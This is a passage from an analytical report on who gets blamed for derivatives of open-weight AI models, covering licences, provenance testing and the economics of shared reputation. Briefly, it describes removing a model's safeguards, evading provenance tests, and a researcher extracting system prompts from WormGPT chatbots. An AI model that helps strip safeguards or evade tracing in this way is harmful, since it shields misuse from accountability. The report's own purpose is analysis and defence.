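The form would still rely on the fine-tuner to report the base model. Someone who has removed a model's refusals may be glad to name the base, because it attracts downloads, but someone passing off another firm's work as their own will not want to. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest outside audits and penalties from the hubs.

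### What licences require

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a derivative, or a product that uses one, to display "Built with Llama" prominently. The name of any new model they make from Llama, or train on its outputs, must begin with "Llama". The licence also assigns to Meta any goodwill that arises from use of the name. Meta will also get bad publicity if a model with "Llama" in its name does harm.

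Any rule that requires derivatives to name their base model publicises that model through dangerous derivatives as well as good ones. The rule still favours the base developer, because respectable firms are more likely to obey it than criminals are.

*Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* describes the licence Moonshot uses for Kimi K2.5, which adds an attribution rule to the permissive MIT licence. A product must display the model's name only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Firms of that size usually have lawyers, moderators and a reputation to protect, so the rule puts Kimi's name on the products least likely to embarrass Moonshot. An anonymous uploader who removes Kimi's refusals does not have to mention Kimi, though many do.

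Most licences require much less. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. These let people modify and sell the model as long as they pass on the licence text and copyright notice, which usually sit in a file that ordinary users never open. Even these are often missing. Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text in only 4.2% of the permissively licensed models they checked. When a model did include a proper notice, 5.75% of the applications using it had kept the notice. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so whether a derivative has "Qwen" in its title depends on the fine-tuner choosing to keep it.

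A naming rule can also disappear over successive derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, so the maker of a third-generation model may never learn that the first generation had such a rule.

Chae and colleagues propose adapting the Apache 2.0 license for AI models. Their version replaces the copyright notice with the model card, which would presumably oblige anyone passing on a model to pass on its history too. It also adds a list of prohibited uses and covers distillation. This would help honest fine-tuners, who now have little guidance. But Chae and colleagues point out that copyright may not cover model weights, since no human wrote them, and that a base developer has few practical ways to find violations.

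A licence can also promote safety without requiring credit to the base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai added one condition to otherwise standard MIT terms: companies that sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some say over the deployers that could reach the most people, but it doesn't make derivatives easier to trace.

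### Composer 2 and Kimi

The American company behind Cursor, a programming tool, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning a base model. Users soon noticed that the model's internal identifier contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor vice president, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base.

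According to deepakness, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had never approached them for a licence, but the posts then disappeared. Moonshot's official account instead congratulated Cursor. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Moonshot was proud to "provide the foundation" and that Cursor used Kimi through another firm, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue the previous November, far above the threshold in the Kimi licence, so it was probably required to credit Moonshot visibly unless the partnership had other terms.

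Critics blamed Cursor for not naming Kimi, and one of its founders agreed that it should have done so from the start. Moonshot got free publicity. Nobody was alleging that Composer 2 had hurt anyone, so the episode shows more about how a base model's developer gets credit for a derivative than about how it gets blamed for one.

Eight months later, the same lineage counted against Moonshot. Two committees of the US House of Representatives had investigated how Chinese models were spreading through American companies. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk". If Cursor does phase them out, Moonshot will lose a prominent customer because it is based in China, and safety training could not prevent that loss.

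### Models with two names, or the wrong one

DeepSeek disclosed its sources more openly. The Qwen and Llama models it distilled from R1 in January 2025 have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Strictly, this name breaks Meta's rule because "Llama" does not come first. Chae and colleagues note that the models come under both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the original base models' terms.

Because the title named both firms, people could blame whichever one they were already discussing. The security company Qualys ran jailbreak tests on the 8B model that month, trying to trick it into answering forbidden questions, and announced that DeepSeek had failed more than half. The headline did not mention Meta, although the weights had started as Meta's. Three months later, Wynn-Williams made her allegation about Llama and DeepSeek against Meta.

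Matt Shumer, an American entrepreneur, named the wrong base model when he released Reflection 70B in September 2024. He called it the best open model in the world and said it was built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores, and programmers who compared the weights concluded that it was a lightly tuned copy of the older Llama 3. Some also suspected that the online demo was running Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised. Critics blamed him and Glaive, the firm that had supplied the training data. Hardly anyone criticised Meta, because the complaint was about false claims that Meta had not made.

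### Testing a suspect model

Users identified Composer 2's base model from a careless label. If there is no label, a tester can compare the models' behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that only requires sending prompts to the suspected derivative and reading its replies. Fine-tuning usually changes a model little, so a derivative still gives the same replies as its base model unusually often, and the method tests for this similarity.

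Suppose Fernhill wants to know whether the Tandem app runs on a derivative of Fern. The test has five steps:

1. Write 1,000 short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model completes "To be or not to" with "be", so that prompt would reveal nothing.
2. Send each prompt to Tandem and to Fern, and record only the first word or word fragment of each reply.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the two agree.
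4. Do the same for Tandem and each of several control models, which are similar in purpose to Fern but certainly not Tandem's ancestors. This gives μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
5. Check whether μ is higher than every one of the control figures by more than chance would explain.

If Tandem agrees with Fern on 460 prompts and with the closest control on 310, the gap is about seven times the standard error, too large to plausibly be chance. If the figures are 330 and 310, a gap that large would occur about 17% of the time even if Tandem were equally similar to both models, so Fernhill has no case. Each extra control adds another chance of a fluke, so the researchers set a stricter threshold for each comparison to keep the overall risk of a fluke at 5%.

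They tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives it identified.

| Models tested | Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | 500 | 100% | 81% |
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 500 | 95% | 56% |
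| Under 1 billion parameters | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts catches more derivatives but also produces more false accusations, because the test starts to detect similarities unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models may often agree because they were trained on similar textbooks. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision (the share of accusations that were correct) fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, so a careless tester would often accuse the wrong developer.

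*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from a later trial of the same test on better-known model families. The test identified 146 of 160 derivatives and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Both teams tested models whose makers were not trying to hide the base model. Nikolić and colleagues expect that someone who knew about the test could add noise to the model's replies to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), which describes a newer method, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade detection. That assumption is much more likely to hold for a start-up that forgot to credit Fern than for a criminal.

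Base developers have the most reason to run such tests, because they want to protect their property. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) presents a method designed for them. The owner keeps a private set of questions, each with an unusual target answer, and claims a suspect model as a derivative if it gives enough of those answers. Fernhill might use this method to demand a licence fee from Tandem, but it would have little reason to publish the result after learning about the sleeping pills.

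### Which model came first

Agreement between two models doesn't show which one is the parent. If Fernhill and a competitor each accuse the other of copying, the test above supports both accusations equally.

Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family to infer which of two models is the parent. They treat each model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to its two children form roughly a right angle. The lines from one child to the parent and to the other child form a smaller angle, about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. The model with the widest angle is therefore probably the parent.

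This gave the right answer for 95.3% of parent-child pairs among 176 language models, although the researchers relied on what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face for the correct answers. The method also requires access to the weights, so it could settle an argument about two published models but not one about Tandem, which offers only a chat window.

### An altered model passed off as the original

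Tracing can also clear a base developer of blame. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) imagine a website that sells illegal images made with an adapter. When someone complains, the owner claims to be running the unmodified open model, and the base developer takes the blame for something it did not publish.

To check this claim, an auditor writes a prompt that describes one of the suspicious images and asks the website for 1,000 pictures. For each picture, software then estimates the number of independent ways in which the neighbouring pictures vary. A chart of these estimates is the model's signature. The auditor makes the same chart many times with the real base model to see how much it varies by chance, then checks whether the website's chart falls outside that range.

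Cheung and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five adapters. The method never flagged the unmodified model as altered, and it detected four adapters. It missed the one trained on photographs of food, presumably because the base model already draws food well. On a standard scale for separating two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 1.000 on this task. It scored 0.855 on the harder task of telling whether a model belongs to the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, and some older methods did better on that one.

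The audit's failure to detect the food adapter suggests that it may also miss deepfake adapters. The other adapters covered Pokémon, paintings, chest X-rays and satellite pictures, most of which look very unlike ordinary photographs. An adapter that adds one woman's face to a model that already draws people may be closer to the food case. The audit is also expensive, because the comparison used about 2.1 million pictures from the base model for each subject. And if the illegal images show child abuse, an ordinary researcher cannot lawfully request a thousand more.

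Even a successful audit would only partly clear the base developer of blame. It would show that somebody had altered the model, but critics could still ask why the model had been so easy to alter.

### The WormGPT variants of 2025

Criminals have good reason to hide a model's origin, but the best-known tracing of their tools did not require statistics. After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers used its name for chatbots on the messaging service Telegram. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, got access to two of them and prompted them to output their standing instructions. One chatbot had been instructed not to answer as the standard version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other used xAI's Grok.

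The sellers were anonymous, but Simonovich had set out to identify the underlying models, so reporters put two familiar names, Grok and Mixtral, in their headlines.

The Grok chatbot appears to have been xAI's own online service with instructions to ignore its rules. If so, there was no derivative, and xAI could close the seller's account. Mistral, however, could do nothing about copies of Mixtral that people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues cite Simonovich's work as evidence that people fine-tune open-weight models for malicious purposes, but that description fits the Mixtral chatbot at most. Readers of the headlines had no reason to think that xAI could stop the misuse and Mistral could not.

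## What does the economics of shared reputation predict?

Producers share a collective reputation when buyers cannot tell them apart. Many wine drinkers have an opinion of Bordeaux wine, for example, but most could not name a vineyard there. Fine-tuners who put "Qwen" or "Llama" in a derivative's title share a reputation with one another and with the base developer in much the same way. Economists have studied collective reputations in farming, wine and cars, and their work helps show how much blame has to reach a base developer before safety becomes profitable.

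### A simple model

Suppose people are using N derivatives of Fernhill's chat model, Fern, and each has a probability p of causing an incident that the public hears about. An incident destroys reputation worth L dollars, counting the losses of everyone who gets blamed, and Fernhill's attribution share is a. For a cost C, Fernhill can give Fern tamper resistance, which makes its safeguards harder to undo by altering the weights. This lowers p by d, but custom worth K goes to rivals whose models refuse less. If Fernhill cares only about money, it will invest when

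a × N × L × d > C + K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 derivatives, that safeguards costing $10 million cut p from 2% to 1%, and that each incident destroys $5 million of reputation. The expected number of incidents then falls from 20 to 10, and the expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. The safeguards pay for themselves if Fernhill receives more than 20% of the $50 million saved. If they also lose Fernhill $5 million of business, the threshold rises to 30%.

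| Situation | Attribution share Fernhill needs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 derivatives, no lost custom | 20% |
| 1,000 derivatives, $5 million of lost custom | 30% |
| 10,000 derivatives, $5 million of lost custom | 3% |
| 200 derivatives, $5 million of lost custom | 150%, so it never pays |
| 1,000 derivatives, $5 million of lost custom, p falls only to 1.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 derivatives, safeguards that do not work | No share is enough |

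Having many derivatives can make up for a small attribution share. If 1.5% of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face are in real use, the same proportion as for models in general, Alibaba has about 2,550 in use. With the other numbers unchanged, it would need an attribution share of only 12%.

If safeguards do not work, d is zero, so the left side of the formula is zero no matter how much blame the developer receives. Meta was roughly in this position with ChatBIT, which better safeguards would not have prevented. For other kinds of misuse, d depends on whether anyone can make safety training hard to remove.

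Safeguards could also bring in more business than they lose. A hospital might choose Fern because its safeguards last, and if such customers brought in $5 million, the threshold would fall to 10%.

The fine-tuners have much less reason to pay for this kind of work. If Fernhill takes 20% of the blame, the freelancer who made NightOwl, one of Fern's derivatives, takes at most 80%. Lowering NightOwl's risk by one percentage point is then worth at most $40,000 to the freelancer, far too little to justify a $10 million research project. Fernhill can spread the same $10 million over all 1,000 derivatives, at $10,000 each. Even $40,000 is an overestimate, because it assumes the freelancer has $4 million of reputation to lose, and a freelancer has less than that.

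Fernhill also can't lose more reputation than it has. Suppose the danger is one disaster that would destroy $5 billion of reputation, and the safeguards lower its probability by one percentage point. The expected saving is still $50 million. But if Fernhill's whole reputation is worth $200 million, it saves at most $2 million, even if it would take all the blame. The law has a similar problem with "judgment-proof" firms, which are too poor to pay for the damage they might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the reasons why firms take too little care. This limit on losses suggests that reputation protects people better against frequent, moderate harms than against rare, terrible ones.

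### If blame depends on what the developer did

The attribution share has been fixed so far, but it probably depends on what Fernhill did and what it promised. Suppose people assign Fernhill 10% of the blame if it does nothing, which makes its expected loss $10 million. If the share stays at 10% after Fernhill invests, the expected loss falls to $5 million, and Fernhill has spent $10 million to save $5 million.

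Now suppose customers and reporters are lenient towards careful developers, and assign Fernhill only 2% of the blame once it has invested. Its loss falls to $1 million, and the $9 million it saves nearly covers the cost of investing. In this example, leniency towards careful developers strengthens the incentive almost as much as doubling the blame for everyone.

It is just as easy to imagine Fernhill's share rising. Fernhill advertises its durable safeguards, somebody removes them anyway, and the story becomes that the company broke its word. If its share rises to 20%, its expected loss is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, the same as before, even though it has halved the number of incidents. EleutherAI did not run this risk with GPT-J because it told everyone that the model had no safeguards.

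A drawback of leniency is that Fernhill might get it for safeguards that only look good. If the safeguards prevent nothing but still reduce Fernhill's share to 2%, Fernhill saves $8 million. Somebody therefore has to test safeguards before a developer gets credit for them.

Under the formula, the twentieth incident also does no less damage than the first. In practice, people may decide after five bad stories that Fern is unsafe and stop paying attention. If so, reducing the number of incidents from 20 to 10 changes nobody's opinion, and a large number of derivatives becomes a reason to give up on making the base model safer.

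### One base developer and many fine-tuners

The theory closest to this situation is in Nocke and Strausz's *Collective Brand Reputation*, which models a "global" producer active in every market and "local" producers each active in only one. A hamburger chain and its franchisees are an example. The quality of a meal depends on both, but buyers know only the chain's name, and they judge it by what they have heard about all the branches.

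Nocke and Strausz find that pooling the evidence in this way gives the global producer a stronger reason to do well, because buyers learn more about the producer whose work affects every branch. But it weakens the local producers' incentives, because each can rely on the others' good work and does little damage to their shared reputation by cutting corners.

Pooling helps because carelessness is easier to detect across many derivatives. If people hear about only 50 derivatives, a careless Fernhill (p = 2%) should expect one incident and a careful one (p = 1%) should expect half an incident, so nobody could tell the two apart. With 1,000 derivatives, the careless Fernhill should expect 20 incidents and the careful one 10. A careful Fernhill would have 20 or more only about once in 300 tries, so someone who counted 20 could be fairly sure that Fernhill had been careless.

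This works only if people know which incidents involved Fern, and model hubs keep patchy records of which models were built from which. People also need to know how many derivatives there are, and Alibaba's count for Qwen is far higher than Hugging Face's. A disagreement that large could hide most of the difference between a careful developer and a careless one.

A franchise also has controls that Fernhill lacks. Nocke and Strausz use the trade-off between the two effects to work out how many local producers should share a brand and how they should divide the revenue with the global one. Fernhill decides neither, since its licence lets anybody make a derivative and Fernhill usually earns nothing when one succeeds. A hamburger chain, by contrast, collects fees from its branches and can close a filthy one. The theory supports the hopeful view that a base developer can be the party with the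 most reason to care, but Fernhill lacks the arrangements that would make the most of that incentive.

### Free-riding by fine-tuners

In agricultural economics, *Collective Reputation and Quality*, by Winfree and McCluskey (2005), treats a region's reputation like a shared fishing ground. Each grower gains by selling poor fruit under the region's good name, and the more growers there are, the lower the reputation they can sustain.

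*The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) gives a more exact and less pessimistic account of group size. In its model, buyers discover quality only after buying. Some firms are competent, meaning that a single investment lets them do better work from then on, while the rest cannot improve. A competent firm invests in the hope that its first product will turn out well and later buyers will offer a higher price.

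As an example with invented numbers, suppose a good product is worth $1 to a buyer and a bad one nothing. Half of all firms are competent. A competent firm that invests makes a good product 95% of the time, and any other firm does so 50% of the time, so the investment adds an average of 45 cents of value per sale. Competent firms share a name only with each other. The table gives the most a competent firm would invest per customer.

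| Firms sharing the name | If nobody checks who invests | If the group expels firms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 cents | 11.4 cents |
| 2 | 12.1 cents | 20.0 cents |
| 3 | 11.6 cents | 25.6 cents |
| 4 | 10.1 cents | 29.4 cents |

A firm on its own invests too little because buyers have seen only one of its products and can conclude little from it. A second firm doubles the evidence, which slightly outweighs the temptation to let the other firm invest instead. With four firms, the temptation outweighs the benefit of the added evidence. If the group can expel members that do not invest, however, each additional firm makes the shared name more valuable and increases the incentive to invest.

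Fishman and colleagues cite some evidence for this. A study of Italian wine found that a shared name had a better reputation when its producers made more bottles and a worse one when there were more producers. In a laboratory experiment, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when buyers knew only the record of the seller they bought from. Average quality still fell as the number of sellers grew.

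Thousands of fine-tuners, some of them incompetent, share the names "Llama" and "Qwen", and nobody expels those who cut corners. A single fine-tuner has practically no effect on Qwen's reputation, so sharing the name gives almost none of them a reason to re-test a derivative's safety. They do have a reason to keep the name, because it may help an unknown fine-tuner attract users. Fishman and colleagues also cite a study of online hiring in which employers paid inexperienced workers more if they belonged to a group with a common label, and a fine-tuner can hope for a similar advantage from having "Qwen" in a derivative's title.

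### Reputations that outlast the people who earned them

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) was probably the first formal model of shared reputation. Members join an organisation and leave it at random, and outsiders judge each of them partly by what earlier members did. If the group has a good name, outsiders trust new members with work that rewards honesty, so the new members stay honest. If it has a bad name, outsiders don't trust them with that work, so they have no reason to behave better than expected. A single period in which everyone is corrupt can therefore ruin a group for a very long time. The version published in 1996 compares this to original sin, because new members suffer long after the guilty have left.

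*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) adds changing conditions to this theory and finds that both good and bad reputations persist. A respected group can stay respected when good behaviour becomes more expensive, while a group with a bad reputation may gain nothing when good behaviour becomes cheaper.

Something similar could happen to successive versions of one base model, because a developer cannot recall old weights. Imagine that Fernhill publishes a careless Fern 1 and, two years later, a very careful Fern 3. People keep making derivatives of Fern 1, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and newspapers keep writing about "Fern". If buyers don't distinguish between versions, Fern 3 will inherit Fern 1's bad reputation and Fernhill will get little in return for its work. Giving the new model a different name would help Fernhill but do nothing about the derivatives of Fern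 1. Levin's result also implies that cheaper methods of tamper resistance might not be enough to rescue a developer, or a whole category of models, that people already distrust.

### When sharing a name makes firms more careful

Shared reputations do not always reduce effort. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) models two firms, each of which may be competent or incompetent, and buyers who remember only the last two sales. Before each sale, a competent firm decides whether to pay for a better chance of good quality.

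If buyers regard one failure as near-proof of incompetence, a firm with its own name may stop trying after it fails, because it cannot change their minds until they forget. If it shares a name with another firm, buyers who see a failure know that the other firm may still be competent, so a good result can still raise their opinion of the name. Neeman and colleagues show that a shared name therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to keep trying when failures are strong evidence of incompetence and the group starts with a poor reputation.

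The same can be true when successes are very revealing and the group starts with a good reputation. A firm that has proved its skill on its own may become complacent, because it can slack for a while and easily recover its good name later. This is harder under a shared name, since buyers always suspect that some members are incompetent.

Parts of this model fit open-weight developers quite well. People remember a vivid safety failure more than many correct answers, and those who worry about open models already have a low opinion of their safeguards. If customers treat "Chinese open-weight models" as one brand, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot may each have more reason to keep investing in safety after a scandal than they would alone. The result also requires that firms do not invest too often or care too much about the future, because a patient firm would rather let others repair the shared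 reputation. Developers do most of their safety training once per release, which helps meet the first condition, but how patient they are is unknown. The model also always has another possible outcome, in which buyers expect no effort and firms make none.

The theory is less useful for derivatives, because the worst its second firm can do is fail to contribute. A fine-tuner can also remove the safeguards that Fernhill paid to build into Fern.

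*The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation* also finds that a shared reputation can lead to higher quality than individual reputations. In its model, buyers recognise good products only some of the time and treat all other products alike. But groups break up unless their members pay each other, even when everyone would be better off in a group. Simple contracts can prevent this, but base developers seldom have such a contract with a fine-tuner. The nearest example so far is Moonshot's partnership covering Cursor's use of Kimi, which involved a large company rather than an anonymous uploader.

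### Whether better tracing would help

*Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) mostly supports the intuition that people take more care when others can trace harm to them. It describes a chain from farms to marketing firms to consumers, in which either farms or marketers may make the food unsafe. Better tracing makes both more careful. If consumers cannot tell which marketer sold them the food, the farm also has less to fear, because nobody can trace the harm back to it. A base developer is in the farm's position. When nobody could tell which app gave the bad advice, or which derivative the app was running, Fernhill did not have to hide anything to avoid blame.

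Saak (2012), in *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Saak assumes that customers observe quality imperfectly, while neighbouring producers observe each other's efforts perfectly. Producers can then make higher profits with a shared reputation, because it lowers the cost of keeping customers' trust. Saak finds that mandatory traceability reduces both welfare and the incentive to provide quality, even before counting the cost of tracing. This is probably because producers who share a reputation have a reason to monitor their neighbours, and they lose that reason when customers can identify which producer is at fault.

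A laboratory experiment supports the claim about neighbours. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, people played a trust game knowing only which group their partner belonged to. When members of a group could punish one another, the threat of punishment alone discouraged bad behaviour.

Saak's assumptions fit a village better than a model hub. *Not a Free Ride*, Saak's plainer account for the International Food Policy Research Institute, is written with smallholder farmers in mind. Fine-tuners are often strangers, and they don't see each other's training data or have any way to punish each other. Pouliot and Sumner's result therefore applies better to them, because tracing would destroy very little useful supervision among them.

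Even so, tracing could reduce Fernhill's incentive in some cases. At present a reporter may blame Fern because it is the only name readers will recognise. If the reporter could easily find out that a particular freelancer had removed the safeguards, the freelancer would get more of the blame and Fernhill less. That might well be fair, but it would lower the attribution share of the one party that can protect all the derivatives at once.

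### Chinese milk and German cars

In 2008, inspectors found melamine, an industrial chemical, in milk from many Chinese dairy companies. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) used customs records and official inspection results to measure the effect on exports. The export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large. These percentages come from the working paper, while the version published in 2022 describes the effect on uncontaminated firms as "sizable".

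The guilty firms lost most of their exports even though others shared the blame, and the innocent firms also lost a great deal. The total loss therefore grew, whereas the simple model assumes that diffuse blame divides a fixed total into smaller shares. A large spillover does not imply that the party at fault will escape losses.

The scandal still weakened the reward for care. If the scandal was going to happen anyway, a company that kept its milk clean avoided only about 36% of the damage (100% − 64%). Suppose a contaminated company would lose $100 million. Clean milk would save it $36 million, so spending $50 million to keep the milk clean would not be worthwhile. If buyers judged the company only by its own record, clean milk would save it the full $100 million, and the spending would be worthwhile.

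Companies that passed the government's inspections did no better than uninspected companies. This weakens the hope that an audit could clear a base developer's name, for example by proving that a website had altered the model it was using. But few of the inspected companies exported milk powder, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result. Foreign buyers may also have distrusted the Chinese government in particular, and a respected independent tester might be more persuasive.

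Some of the losses could have come from import bans rather than damaged reputation. But the pattern was similar in countries that had not banned Chinese dairy products.

The spillover was smaller where buyers had better information about which firms were involved. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of contaminated firms, and foreign ones usually did not. But *The Impact of Media on Trade* finds that greater media exposure to the scandal lowered the perceived quality of Chinese milk, by the equivalent of at least $4 for a typical increase in exposure. The two findings are compatible because people who hear only that Chinese milk is dangerous will avoid all of it, instead of just the milk from the companies at fault.

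Programmers who choose base models are more like the readers with the list, because they can usually look up what a derivative came from. The Belgians who read that ChatGPT had driven a man to suicide were like the readers without the list, and OpenAI was like an innocent dairy, blamed for a product it had not made. So Fernhill's own conduct probably affects its reputation more among professional customers than among the general public.

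The other scandal broke in 2015, when Volkswagen was found to have used software to cheat on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured the effect on the other German carmakers. Buyers valued these companies' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and the companies' annual sales fell by 34.6%. Internet searches and Twitter comments also suggested that damage to reputation was the cause.

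These were some of the best-known companies in the world, and buyers knew a BMW from a Volkswagen. But they seem to have reasoned that if one German manufacturer had cheated, others might have too. Neeman and colleagues mention that Volkswagen had advertised "The power of German engineering", which encouraged people to think of the companies together.

This reasoning makes even more sense for derivatives than for German carmakers. The carmakers share a country and some habits, but all derivatives of Fern start from the same weights. If NightOwl gives dangerous advice about sleeping pills, people have good reason to wonder whether the other 999 derivatives and Fern itself have the same problem, and so for the incident to affect their view of Fern's developer.

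Neither study quite measures an attribution share, because both examine competitors at the same stage of production, not a supplier and the firms that alter its product. Bai and colleagues come closer by finding that supply chain structure affected the spillover, especially where firms relied on fragmented networks of suppliers and buyers. Open-weight models also have a fragmented supply chain, but nobody has measured how much a base developer loses when a derivative fails.

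### The reputation of the whole AI industry

People may also blame "AI" in general. Trout worries about an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, which turned many people against nuclear power as a whole. All developers would share the damage to the industry's reputation, so each would do too little to prevent it.

Suppose there are ten developers of equal size, and a disaster would cost them $1 billion of goodwill in total. One of them could spend $10 million to lower the probability of a disaster by two percentage points. This would be worth $20 million to the industry but only $2 million to that developer, so the developer would not do it.

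The argument is sound but easy to overstate. The developer that caused the disaster would suffer its own losses, as the contaminated dairies did, on top of its share of the industry's loss. A shared reputation makes developers less careful than would be best for the industry as a whole. It makes them less careful than they would be with individual reputations only if the developer at fault escapes some of the damage or careful developers are harmed too. The milk scandal is good evidence that careful producers can be harmed, and the Belgian coverage of Chai, which misidentified EleutherAI's model as ChatGPT, shows both effects at once.

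Developers could lower the cost by acting together. Much of C is research, and Trout points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that its benefits spill over to competitors. If ten developers split the $10 million and all used the result, each would pay $1 million and none would lose customers to a laxer rival in the group. In the simple model, the attribution share each needs would fall from 30% to 2%. A developer outside the group could still undercut them all.

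Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, cover the largest companies against catastrophes. The owners would then have a financial reason to watch one another, much like Saak's farmers. The proposal is for a few big developers, so it would leave out the freelancer who made NightOwl.

### How AI models differ from milk and cars

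Most theories of reputation assume that buyers want quality and punish the seller when they do not get it. This fits the man who took sleeping pills after wine, because he was Tandem's customer, but not a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. She never chose the model, so she has no business to take elsewhere, and the person who made the picture got what he wanted. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents involving a firm's product, where the market adds to the pressure from the law, from other kinds of catastrophe, where it adds much less.

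Some customers also prefer models with fewer safeguards. Stability AI lost users when it kept sexual images out of its training data, whereas a dairy doesn't lose business by keeping melamine out of its milk. If demand for uncensored models is strong, K could be far larger than $5 million, and the threshold could rise above 100% even for a famous developer.

The loss also depends on the product's price. A dairy loses a sale whenever a frightened parent buys another brand. Fernhill gives Fern away, so it is harmed only if the people who stop downloading it would otherwise have bought its online service, worked for it or invested in it. L is therefore likely to be much smaller for a research group like EleutherAI than for a company that sells cloud computing, even when the derivative and the harm are identical.

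Dairies and car companies can usually see what they are selling and stop selling it, but Fernhill has no such control over derivatives. It may have more control over its name than over its weights. If it could reserve the name "Fern" for derivatives that passed a safety test, the name would work more like the brands in Fishman and colleagues' theory that expel careless members. Google, which also gives away software for others to modify, has tried this with Android.

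## How did Google protect the Android name from other firms' devices?

Google publishes the source code of Android, its operating system for phones and other devices, under an open-source licence. Anyone can download and change the code, then sell a device that runs the result, much as anyone can fine-tune Fern. By July 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android, according to *Judgment of the Court* (2026), the ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU) on Google's contracts with manufacturers.

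Google made Android's code open but kept control of the "Android" trademark and its own apps, including the Play Store, which people use to install other apps. To use the name or the apps, a manufacturer has to show that its device is compatible with other Android devices.

### What a manufacturer has to do

The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* sets out the conditions. In practice, a manufacturer goes through these steps:

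1. It adapts the open code to its own hardware.
2. It checks the device against the Compatibility Definition Document, a list of requirements. For Android 12 this had over 140 pages, according to Esper, a company that sells software for managing Android devices.
3. It runs the Compatibility Test Suite, a free program that tests whether the device behaves as apps expect.
4. If the device passes, the manufacturer can ask Google for a licence to its apps and prepare to use the trademark. A further set of tests covers how well Google's apps run.

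The tests mainly check whether apps work. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document* says no test suite can be comprehensive, because software can confirm that the graphics functions respond correctly but not that a picture appears on the screen.

Google also used contracts. To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to sign a distribution agreement, and before that, an anti-fragmentation agreement. The anti-fragmentation agreement required every device the manufacturer sold that ran Android or a fork (a system made by altering Android's code) to meet Google's compatibility rules, even if the device had no Google apps. A company selling fifty ordinary Android phone models therefore risked losing the Play Store on all of them if it added one phone with an incompatible fork.

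Manufacturers had little choice about signing. The General Court, a lower EU court, called the Play Store a "must have". Google also kept some software interfaces out of the open code, and many apps would not work properly without them. The technical gap between Google's interfaces and the open code widened over the years.

### Slow security updates

Passing a test before launch does not keep a phone secure, because people keep finding flaws for years. Google can fix a flaw in its own code, but for most phones the manufacturer then has to adapt the fix, and often a network operator has to approve it.

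Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015) found in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* that this worked badly. They used daily records of which Android version was running on 20,400 devices, whose owners had installed a research app, from July 2011 to July 2015. On average, 87.7% of the devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical flaws, and each device received 1.26 updates a year. Google released a fix in December 2012 for a flaw that let attackers insert code into web traffic, but a quarter of the phones connecting to the Play Store were still vulnerable in June 2015.

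The researchers also gave each group of devices a score out of ten:

score = 4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version found on any device in the group, and m is the average number of known flaws not yet fixed on any device in the group.

| Devices | f | u | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own Nexus range | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
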